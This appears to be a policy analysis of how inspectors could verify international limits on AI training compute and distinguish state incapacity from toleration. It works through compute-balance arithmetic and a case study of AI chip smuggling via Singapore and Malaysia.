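Most of these mistakes leave something out and so lower the reported total. Consistent underreporting is therefore weak evidence of deliberate evasion, as it is with forgotten items in a chip registry. Inspectors can ask the developer to apply its counting method to old runs that were far from any threshold. If the mistakes are honest, the method should leave out the same things in those runs.

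### The compute balance

Inspectors can check a developer's totals against its hardware. A compute balance is the number of operations that declared chips could have performed, minus the number that declared work explains. Suppose a declared data center has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that on average. This percentage is its utilization. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the chips perform

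20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the declared work adds up to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, only 0.2 × 10^25 is unexplained, too little for a run that the EU would want to know about. But the 40% is an estimate, and an honest estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points, which would change the total by about 1.6 × 10^25.

| Actual utilization | Operations performed (FLOP) | Unexplained operations (FLOP) |
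|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | −1.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 0.2 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

At 50%, the data center could have completed an undeclared run nearly twice the European threshold. At 30%, the developer has declared more work than its chips could do, so either the declaration or the estimate is wrong.

A run of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about six percentage points of utilization at this data center. To detect it at three standard deviations, as in nuclear accounting, inspectors would need a utilization estimate with a standard deviation of about two points. Monitoring for longer wouldn't help if the error were the same every day.

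Large data centers are the hardest to check this way, because the same run takes up only 1.3 percentage points of utilization at a site with 100,000 chips. At the hall with 4,000 chips, it takes up 32 points, so the operator would have to give up most of its other work to fit the run in.

Better records can make the utilization estimate less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips do, inspectors verify it, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator can account for 97% of them, 1.3 million remain unexplained. Even at full theoretical speed, those could yield only 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of a reportable run.

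This depends on whether the 97% is true, since an operator could list a secret run as ordinary customer work. Inspectors would want the scheduling logs showing which job used which chips, the repair records for chips that were out of service, and the dated copies of a model that engineers save during training. They could compare all of this with measurements of power and network traffic.

They can also estimate the size of a declared run from the model. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only those count. A model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP for this model would need to explain the difference.

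H100s also have built-in counters for operations, data traffic and power, as Ansari notes, but these are meant for finding software faults, and the chips' owner may be able to tamper with them. Inspectors could use them to settle an honest disagreement about utilization, but shouldn't rely on them to detect deliberate misreporting.

The parties to an agreement also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, rather than seismologists' findings, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. The parties to a compute agreement would similarly have to choose the smallest undeclared run that inspectors must be able to detect.

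Even a perfect balance covers only declared chips, so it would not reveal a run in the undeclared hall or on smuggled chips.

### Could the government have missed it?

Suppose inspectors learn that the 4,000 chips in the hall spent 100 days training a single model. The run used about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to require a report under either set of rules. If the government couldn't have known about the run, it can't have arranged or tolerated it.

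Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about data centers with 1,000, so a foreign satellite might miss a hall of this size. The host government has better tools, including sales records, tax files, police and the ability to question the people who build data centers. At the price given in the draft treaty, the chips cost about $125 million, and a bank and a customs office should both have noticed the purchase. The draft would give governments ten days to find every cluster with more than 1,000 chips, but a ministry with nine people would surely need longer.

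The hall needs four megawatts before cooling, which is enough for the local utility to know about it but not enough to attract a minister's attention. A site with 20,000 chips would need five times as much, and it is harder to believe that nobody senior would ask what it was for.

However, the government can learn little from power use about a training run inside a declared data center. The center with 20,000 chips could complete the same run in about 20 days. It draws roughly 20 megawatts whenever its chips are busy, whether they are training a model or computing for customers, so the government could know everything about the building without knowing about the run.

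Ownership is therefore often more informative than size. If a private company owns the data hall and planned to sell the model, the government may well have been unaware. If the defense ministry owns it, part of the government knew, but the leadership may not have. State-owned companies fall in between, because a government that owns hundreds of companies doesn't know what each one computes. Inspectors should ask who approved the chip purchase, who paid for the electricity, and who received the model.

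The government's reaction is also useful evidence. The draft treaty would require a state that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it. If the government stops the run within days and hands over the company's records, it looks like a victim of private evasion. If it had the power to intervene but let the last three weeks of training finish, it at least tolerated the run.

### Refused visits and vetoed inspections

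Inspectors investigating the run want logs as well as access to the chips, and an honest operator has more reason to protect the logs than the chips. Daley warns that even summary records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the records and analyze them later with better tools. A refusal to hand over complete logs is therefore weak evidence of evasion.

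Under managed access, inspectors could ask a narrower question, such as whether any job used more than 1,000 chips for more than a week, and check the answer on site without copying anything. If the state refuses this too, a wish to protect secrets becomes a less plausible explanation for its refusal.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could either presume that an uncooperative party has committed a substantive violation or treat its refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. The second option seems better for the hall because it allows a prompt response without having to determine motive.

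The draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. This would make it hard to truck away 500 servers, but an operator can delete logs in minutes. Inspectors investigating a training run therefore need copies of the logs, or at least a tamper-evident trace of them, made before anyone became suspicious.

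The draft also lets a state obstruct an inspection through procedure. A council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centers. The inspected state must also approve the members of the team, so it could reject one inspector after another. Inspectors looking for obstruction should count these vetoes and rejections along with refusals of physical access. A council member that approves inspections everywhere except at its own military sites may have an honest reason, but it should have to explain its refusal.

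### Totals just under the threshold

Suppose the company that owns the hall has reported five earlier runs to its government, all between 9.5 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Similar bunching in the Chinese air-quality data pointed to false reports, but a developer can control a run's size precisely enough to stay below 10^25 FLOP without lying.

Training runs may also fall below a fixed threshold without any attempt at evasion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train one year might take 5 × 10^24 the next.

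The inspectors should therefore check whether the reported totals are true. Suppose one run occupied the 4,000 chips for 93 days, and the company reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the chips would have performed 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the report implies a utilization of 30%. If the company's smaller runs imply 40%, the actual total was probably about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single low utilization figure could be due to broken equipment or inefficient software. If utilization falls to 30% in all five runs that end just below the threshold, and in none of the others, false reporting becomes the better explanation.

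It still isn't clear who made the false reports. Under the European rules, the company avoids extra duties by staying below the threshold, and the government gains nothing obvious. Under a treaty, both might gain. Inspectors can compare the figures the company filed with those the ministry passed on. If the company reported 1.3 × 10^25 and the ministry reported 9.6 × 10^24, the change happened inside the government.

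### Missing logs and altered logs

When inspectors ask for the hall's logs, they may find that none exist. Logs take up space, operators often delete them on a schedule, and a weak state may never have required operators to keep them. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of operators in evading states have no logs from last year, compared with 60% in states that merely lack capacity. Missing logs would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Inspectors should check whether the operator kept logs from other months, because a gap that covers exactly the 100 days of the run is much more suspicious than an empty archive.

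As with registry entries, alterations are stronger evidence than omissions. If 2% of the first group and 30% of the second have altered logs, the ratio is 15. Suppose the hall's logs show thousands of small jobs for customers, but its network equipment recorded heavy traffic among all 4,000 chips for 100 days. The logs are probably false, because chips exchange far more data when thousands of them train a model together than when they answer customers' questions, at least with current methods. The company should also have invoices for the customers it claims to have served.

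However, the company could have altered the logs on its own, just as it could have forged an invoice. Differences between the company's copy and the ministry's would help to show who made the change, as they would with the totals.

Operators could make later changes to their logs easier to detect by sending inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's log file, a short code calculated from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. If anyone edits the file afterward, the code no longer matches. Inspectors still couldn't tell from the code whether the logs were true when written, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would have to plan the false logs from the first day.

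### What the model was for

Leaders who break an agreement to gain an advantage would probably do it for military or cyber capabilities, so inspectors will want to know what the hall's model can do. They can't learn this from the amount of computation used. A model that is good at writing software may also be good at finding security flaws, whether or not its developer intended this. Inspectors can learn more from the training data, the tests that engineers ran on the finished model and the list of recipients. A company that sold the model to banks to protect their networks had a commercial reason to build it, but if the only copy went to an intelligence agency, at least one part of the government was probably involved.

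Missing reports concentrated in military work can mislead inspectors in the same way as closed army sites. Suppose the state failed to report six of eight training runs at defense institutes (75%) but only nine of 90 elsewhere (10%). The difference would look deliberate even if the ministry that collects the reports had no legal right to demand them from the military. Inspectors could check whether the defense institutes file the other reports they owe civilian agencies, such as lists of hazardous chemicals. If they file those on time and omit only their training runs, a lack of legal authority is a weak explanation for the omissions.

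The draft treaty's approach to purpose is troubling because it would presume that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. Credible evidence of such an attempt could justify sabotage or even military strikes as a last resort. The hall could cross the limit of 10^24 FLOP in a week, so the presumption could apply to a private company whose government knew nothing about the training run.

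Under the draft's safeguards, a state would have five days to explain itself, other measures would normally come before force, and the council would review any use of force. The assumption may justify stopping the run, since halting a legitimate project for a few weeks does limited harm, but an attack would require much stronger evidence about who ordered the run and why.

### What verification tools can do now

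Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify large-scale computing. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The first three need relatively little preparation, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

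The table combines their assessment with those of Ansari and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Tool | What it could reveal about the hall's run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips are in the hall | Usable now with the host's permission |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Who ordered the run and why | Usable now, but depends on people's willingness to talk |
| Cloud billing records | How long a customer used the chips | Usable now, but omits private clusters |
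| Power measurements | Whether thousands of chips were busy | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether the chips were training a model | Works with cooperative operators |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the operator described the job truthfully | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Needs development |
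| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | How many operations the chips performed | Needs years of development |

The entries for power and job classification should be read with some caution. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power measurements can't distinguish training from a large climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

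Meters inside chips would help most with the compute balance, but they are far from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared. A separate device next to each chip might be ready sooner, because installers could add it to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

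They also consider it promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. The connections would carry enough data to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the equipment but wouldn't need to see the operator's code.

The existing tools are more useful for judging intent than this list might suggest. A perfect meter would show that the hall performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations but not whether a minister knew about them, which an engineer who attended the planning meetings might be able to say. The draft treaty therefore includes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and makes retaliation against them a violation. These protections would help most in states where speaking to inspectors is dangerous, though those states would also be the least likely to let a witness leave.

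Developers may also be able to spread a training run across several sites, so no single site looks large enough to matter. The main proposed countermeasure is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for large buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because only a few companies make advanced chips, while hidden data centers may be hard to detect. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of fairly small clusters and restrict research into training across several sites. Cloud companies could also check their customers' identities and warn regulators when one accumulates a large number of chip-hours, although regulators would have to combine figures from different companies.

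These countermeasures would demand more from weak states. A ministry that struggles to find a hall with 4,000 chips would have to find every cluster with more than 16 H100s, and it would miss many of them even when acting in good faith. Inspectors would then need a new baseline for how many clusters it is likely to miss unintentionally.

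## Diversion of controlled AI chips

Most countries make no advanced AI chips, so someone probably imported the 4,000 chips in the undeclared hall. If the exporting country restricts chip exports, the sale may have broken its law long before anyone left the hall out of a declaration. Such a sale would be diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or use that the rules forbid. Governments have not yet signed a treaty on training runs, but the diversion of AI chips has already led to arrests, seizures and public disagreements between states, so we can apply the four tests to real governments.

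### How a chip leaves legal trade

AI chips usually travel inside servers that hold several chips each. In a resale, a company in a third country buys servers openly and ships them on to China. The shipments can be small. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, averaging $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server.

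Smugglers get servers past customs officers by falsely declaring them, for example as computer parts. Front companies deceive the seller by hiding who owns the buyer or who will use the chips. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the companies that sold them lacked the usual credentials.

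In a remote rental, the chips never enter China. A company installs them in a data center in a country such as Malaysia, and Chinese customers use them over the internet. Renting is nearly as good for the customer as owning the chips, but US law treated the two very differently until November 2026.

| Route | US law before November 19, 2026 | US law now |
|---|---|---|
| Resale to China | Illegal without a license | Illegal without a license |
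| False label on a controlled shipment | Illegal | Illegal |
| Front company for a Chinese buyer | Illegal without a license | Illegal without a license |
| Remote rental to Chinese companies | Generally legal | Needs a license above a size threshold |

A single company can combine these routes. It might rent out most of its chips legally and ship the rest to China, and the legal business would explain why it needed so many.

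### The US rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a license to send these chips to China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. Since December 2025, the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to mainland China.

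Rental was outside these rules because BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export it regulated. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the exception on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that already applies while BIS collects comments. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. The requirement also covers data centers that take on such customers after receiving their chips. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, to continue serving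 them. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The threshold is 12 million, so the number of chips that reaches it is

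12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750.

At 40% of full speed, 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The hall's 4,000 chips are more than five times the 750-chip threshold.

The threshold applies to each data center and to groups of linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider serving Chinese customers separately. Rentals that cluster just below 750 chips could therefore result from lawful planning, as could training runs that end just below a reporting threshold.

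The new rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the seller files certain reports. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Those countries could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

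The US export controls on AI chips are unilateral, and neither Malaysia nor Singapore has agreed by treaty to enforce them. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore breaks no promise when a smuggler violates US law there, just as Armenia broke none when European goods passed through it on the way to Russia.

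Judging each government by its own law is fairer. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping powerful AI chips of US origin. Singapore prosecutes companies that lie about who will get the servers they buy. If either government let people break these laws when it could have stopped them, that would be toleration in the full sense. The United States may still punish a state that did nothing wrong under its own law, but it would be doing so for refusing to help rather than for cheating.

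### How many chips reach China

The best current estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled to China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip can count as several.

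Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these chips, and Epoch allows for more because much smuggling goes undetected. The share that has been detected is unknown, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Investigators and journalists have found about 45% of the smuggled chips if the median is right, but only 19% if the top of the range is. The count of nearly 300,000 is not a firm minimum, because it includes missing chips that their owners may later find in a warehouse.

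Other estimates are broadly compatible with Epoch's. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reports data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At one kilowatt per chip, this would be about 1.5 million chips, near the top of Epoch's range, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

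Public documents reveal only a tiny part of the trade. Kondi found purchases and shipments totaling about $15 million, enough to buy roughly 500 chips at the price the universities paid, and considers this almost certainly an undercount. Estimates that start from known cases are also biased toward clumsy smugglers, since nobody knows how many skilled ones there are.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. US officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

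The US side of the official record is a one-page joint statement from November 16, 2026 (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents conducted an end-use check with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose what the check found, and they announced no charges against Megaspeed.

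Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had published its own account four days earlier. Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. They learned of the US interest in Megaspeed only on June 24, the day of the check, when the US investigation was at least six months old.

Companies under investigation had bought the servers and shipped them through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared. Neither a check at Megaspeed in Singapore nor paperwork filed there could answer that question.

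On the day of the check, the police also interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, gave back her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

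According to press reports collected by Grunewald, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own audit found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37%, is what nuclear accounting calls "material unaccounted for". Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips.

The second count may well be right, but Nvidia sold the chips and has an interest in the answer. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. An independent inspector could settle the question by checking serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records. Serial numbers would also show whether anyone had moved servers between warehouses and counted them twice.

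On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited in the rule (document 2026-23999) a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had occurred.

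One of the seven companies is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says the subsidiary never diverted controlled chips. As with prevented end-use checks, BIS can list a company because of a risk, without proving what the company did. The listing is weak evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and it isn't evidence of what any government in the region knew or wanted.

### Why concentration tells us little

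We can set aside the concentration test for both Malaysia and Singapore. The US rules described here control only advanced chips, so there are no breaches involving less valuable goods to compare against. Even if smugglers did prefer the newest controlled chips, profit would explain that preference.

The buyers' identities are slightly more informative, but about China rather than the transit countries. Kondi found that most of the universities and institutes that bought restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. This suggests that parts of the Chinese state benefit from the trade. However, China never agreed to the American rules, and the buyers' strategic value doesn't show what officials in the transit countries knew.

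### Malaysia

In their statements, the US departments and Singapore's ministry do not accuse Malaysia of blocking inspectors, and Malaysia may never have had the chance to block any. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

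This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's statement that it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", since the servers' declared destination was Malaysia. Perhaps Singapore's police asked informally, or the request stopped at an office that never told the prime minister. If a request did reach Malaysia, its date and the reply would be among the most useful evidence in the case.

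China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (2026). The gap is consistent with smuggling because exporters have a reason to underreport shipments that may be illegal in Malaysia but not in China. In Fisman and Wei's study of trade between Hong Kong and China, it was the importers who had a reason to lie.

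Differences in recording rules, rather than smuggling, could explain part of the gap. Customs offices often record imports by the country that made the goods, but exports by the next known destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. To test this, analysts could compare the two countries' records for electronics that nobody has reason to smuggle.

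False labels would also produce a gap, since a server declared as a component is counted under a different category in Malaysia's statistics. If this is the main cause, Malaysia should have recorded more component exports to China than China recorded component imports from Malaysia. Whatever the cause, customs statistics rely on what traders declare, so the discrepancy points to private evasion, though Malaysia could have noticed it by comparing the two countries' figures.

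Malaysian customs has caught some of these shipments. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, where the exporter had declared them as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 it intercepted another 30 servers, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million) and declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) reported that customs linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Officials withheld the servers' origin and destination because the investigation was still open.

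The seizures are evidence against a general policy of ignoring smuggling. Both came before the Megaspeed case drew worldwide attention in November, although the United States had been pressing Malaysia since 2025. But together they were worth only about $25 million, less than 2% of a year's smuggling if the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling and the pace has continued. A customs service that wants to stop smuggling but has poor information might catch that little, and so might one that stops only the most careless smugglers.

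The false labels took little skill, so a private syndicate could easily have made them. The concealment test would be informative if the servers had left with genuine permits based on false information, because someone in government would then have approved them. In the seizures, the exporters apparently had no permits.

Malaysia requires a permit to export AI chips, but customs officers have no list of the chips that might leave the country, because importers don't need a license and data centers don't have to disclose who uses their computers.

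Several things could explain that gap. Most governments have little reason to license computer imports, and renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally legal until November 19. But Malaysia also had a reason not to ask questions. Data centers made up 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data center capacity serves the Chinese market, as Teoh reported.

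The trade minister's statements are harder to assess. On November 10, Johari Abdul Ghani said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary wasn't under investigation, because Malaysia lacked "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said that it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether the chips had left the country. On December 1, he told parliament that his officials didn't know who was importing the chips.

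If the officials didn't know who the importers were, the absence of credible evidence on November 10 meant very little. A government surprised by the diversion would probably have acted much like one that had tolerated it and then faced the threat of US controls, so the quick change is weak evidence either way.

In the same speech to parliament, Johari said that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Malaysia would use the list to track the chips in a public registry. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new US rules without proper customer records.

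Malaysia's request for the US list is consistent with incapacity, since a government that wants to enforce the controls but lacks records should welcome another country's. But an unwilling government could easily make the same request, and Malaysia could collect much of the information itself. It has told the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to do business with the seven blacklisted companies, and it could also tell them to report the serial numbers and owners of their chips. The US list would still help with servers that pass through an airport warehouse and never reach a data center.

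Anwar also told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing there. A government can disagree with such conditions and still enforce its own permit rule. The evidence is consistent with weak enforcement, some toleration before November, or both. It does not establish that Malaysian leaders arranged or knowingly protected the smuggling.

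### Singapore

Singapore's conduct shows little sign of obstruction. It had opened its own investigation before it knew of any American interest. Its police worked with BIS on the June 2025 check and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive the same day. Singapore also took her passport. A government that wanted to protect Megaspeed could have allowed the check, but it would have had no obvious reason to take the passport.

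Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses that include fraud over the purchase of servers. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Charges don't show that the accused are guilty, but they are stronger evidence of a government's willingness to enforce than seizures are, because prosecutors have to present their evidence in public and can lose.

The decision to let Megaspeed's former chief executive leave may reflect legal limits rather than leniency. The police said that they lacked the evidence to charge her over the declarations, and a state that follows its own laws can't hold someone's passport forever. The decision would be more suspicious if the police already had records showing that the servers had gone to China, but Singapore says that it was still trying to get such records.

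Some of those records belonged to Supermicro, a US company that supplied servers. According to Singapore's ministry, Supermicro's cooperation was limited, so officials asked the US authorities for help in July 2025. They repeated the request several times from September onward and received little in response. Singapore's explanation is easy to check, because both governments should have copies of the requests.

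The US government may have had good reasons for sharing little. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China, and prosecutors are often reluctant to release evidence before a trial. Senior US and Singaporean officials discussed Megaspeed in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

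The other tests add little. If the declarations filed in Singapore were false, the companies that made them deceived Singapore's government, among others. Shipping servers through Singapore without selling them there is ordinary trade, and if their final destination was skillfully disguised, the companies did it.

On the evidence so far, Singapore looks willing to enforce its own law, but its main weakness as an enforcer is that this law is fairly narrow. Its prosecutors can pursue a company that lies about where servers are going. A company that told the truth might break US law without committing this kind of fraud. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said he doesn't want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" around US controls, but his government has chosen not to enforce those controls as such. It announced that choice, so inspectors don't need the four tests to detect it.

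### Washington's own enforcement

The United States asks other governments to enforce its chip rules, so its own record is a useful baseline. The country clearly has some capacity to enforce them, since the Departments of Commerce and Justice report that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after the joint check and about two years after the investigation began. By comparison, its 2022 policy on prevented checks can lead to a listing in little more than four months. BIS needed only to find a significant risk, which was presumably apparent by June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

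A staff shortage could explain part of the delay. The Justice Department may also have wanted to protect its criminal investigation, although the check and interview had already alerted the company. The pause in export control actions affecting China could explain some of the delay after October 2025, but not the four months before.

US officials disagree about who was responsible. Pereira reports in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that Commerce "had the pen". A senator had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. BIS announced the listing that same month, which suggests that paperwork wasn't the main obstacle by then. If a foreign government had waited 17 months and then acted within weeks of a public outcry, American analysts would probably suspect it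 of having tolerated the diversion.

One gap in enforcement is certainly the result of a choice rather than a lack of skill. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, which would have made it harder to keep buying through a sister company. BIS suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The suspension may be sensible diplomacy, but until it ends, BIS has to list such affiliates one at a time, as it did with several Megaspeed companies.

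Even the new listing's reach is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noted that it omits the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is illegal, wherever the chips were made. A customs officer in Malaysia could therefore misread the rule in good faith.

The United States wrote the rules and could demand Nvidia's sales records, yet it took two years to list one company. This doesn't excuse other governments, but it lowers the standard we should expect of a willing state. Slow action by a government that lacks those records is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates diversion.

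### Evidence that would separate incapacity from toleration

For Malaysia, the most useful evidence would show what officials knew and what they did once they had the means to act. Much of this evidence should already be in government files.

| Evidence | Expected if the state is unable | Expected if the state is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Permit files since July 2025 | Slow, patchy checks on all sensitive exports | Careful checks on other goods, but few on AI chips |
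| Foreign requests for information | Requests lost or passed between offices | Senior officials read them and told staff to wait |
| Reports from customs officers | Officers rarely recognized the servers | Officers raised concerns and superiors closed the cases |
| Conduct after receiving an importer list | Inspections begin soon | Little changes |

Washington could produce the last kind of evidence by granting Malaysia's request. Under the November rule, most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia need a license, and sellers must report exempt exports, so BIS should soon have most of the names. It could share them in confidence if the public registry would expose commercial secrets. The list would also remove the stated reason for weak enforcement, which would make Malaysia's next actions more informative.

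Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transit state is equally likely to be unable or unwilling to stop chip diversion. Suppose also that 80% of unable states would inspect most of the listed importers within 90 days, compared with 30% of unwilling ones. If the state carries out the inspections, the probability that it is unable rises from 50% to 80/(80 + 30), or 73%. If it doesn't, the probability that it is unwilling rises from 50% to 70/(70 + 20), or 78%. The inspections should include serial number checks and unannounced visits, because an unwilling state could otherwise visit a few offices and claim to have finished.

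The equivalent test for Singapore is to give its police the Supermicro records. If they then bring charges or name the servers' final destination, a lack of information probably held them back. If the records plainly show false declarations and the police still do nothing, Singapore will need another explanation for their inaction.

For the United States, the relevant documents are the internal recommendations on Megaspeed. The delay was a choice if BIS staff proposed a listing in the summer of 2025 and a senior official stopped it, but it was due to incapacity if nobody had time to write the proposal.
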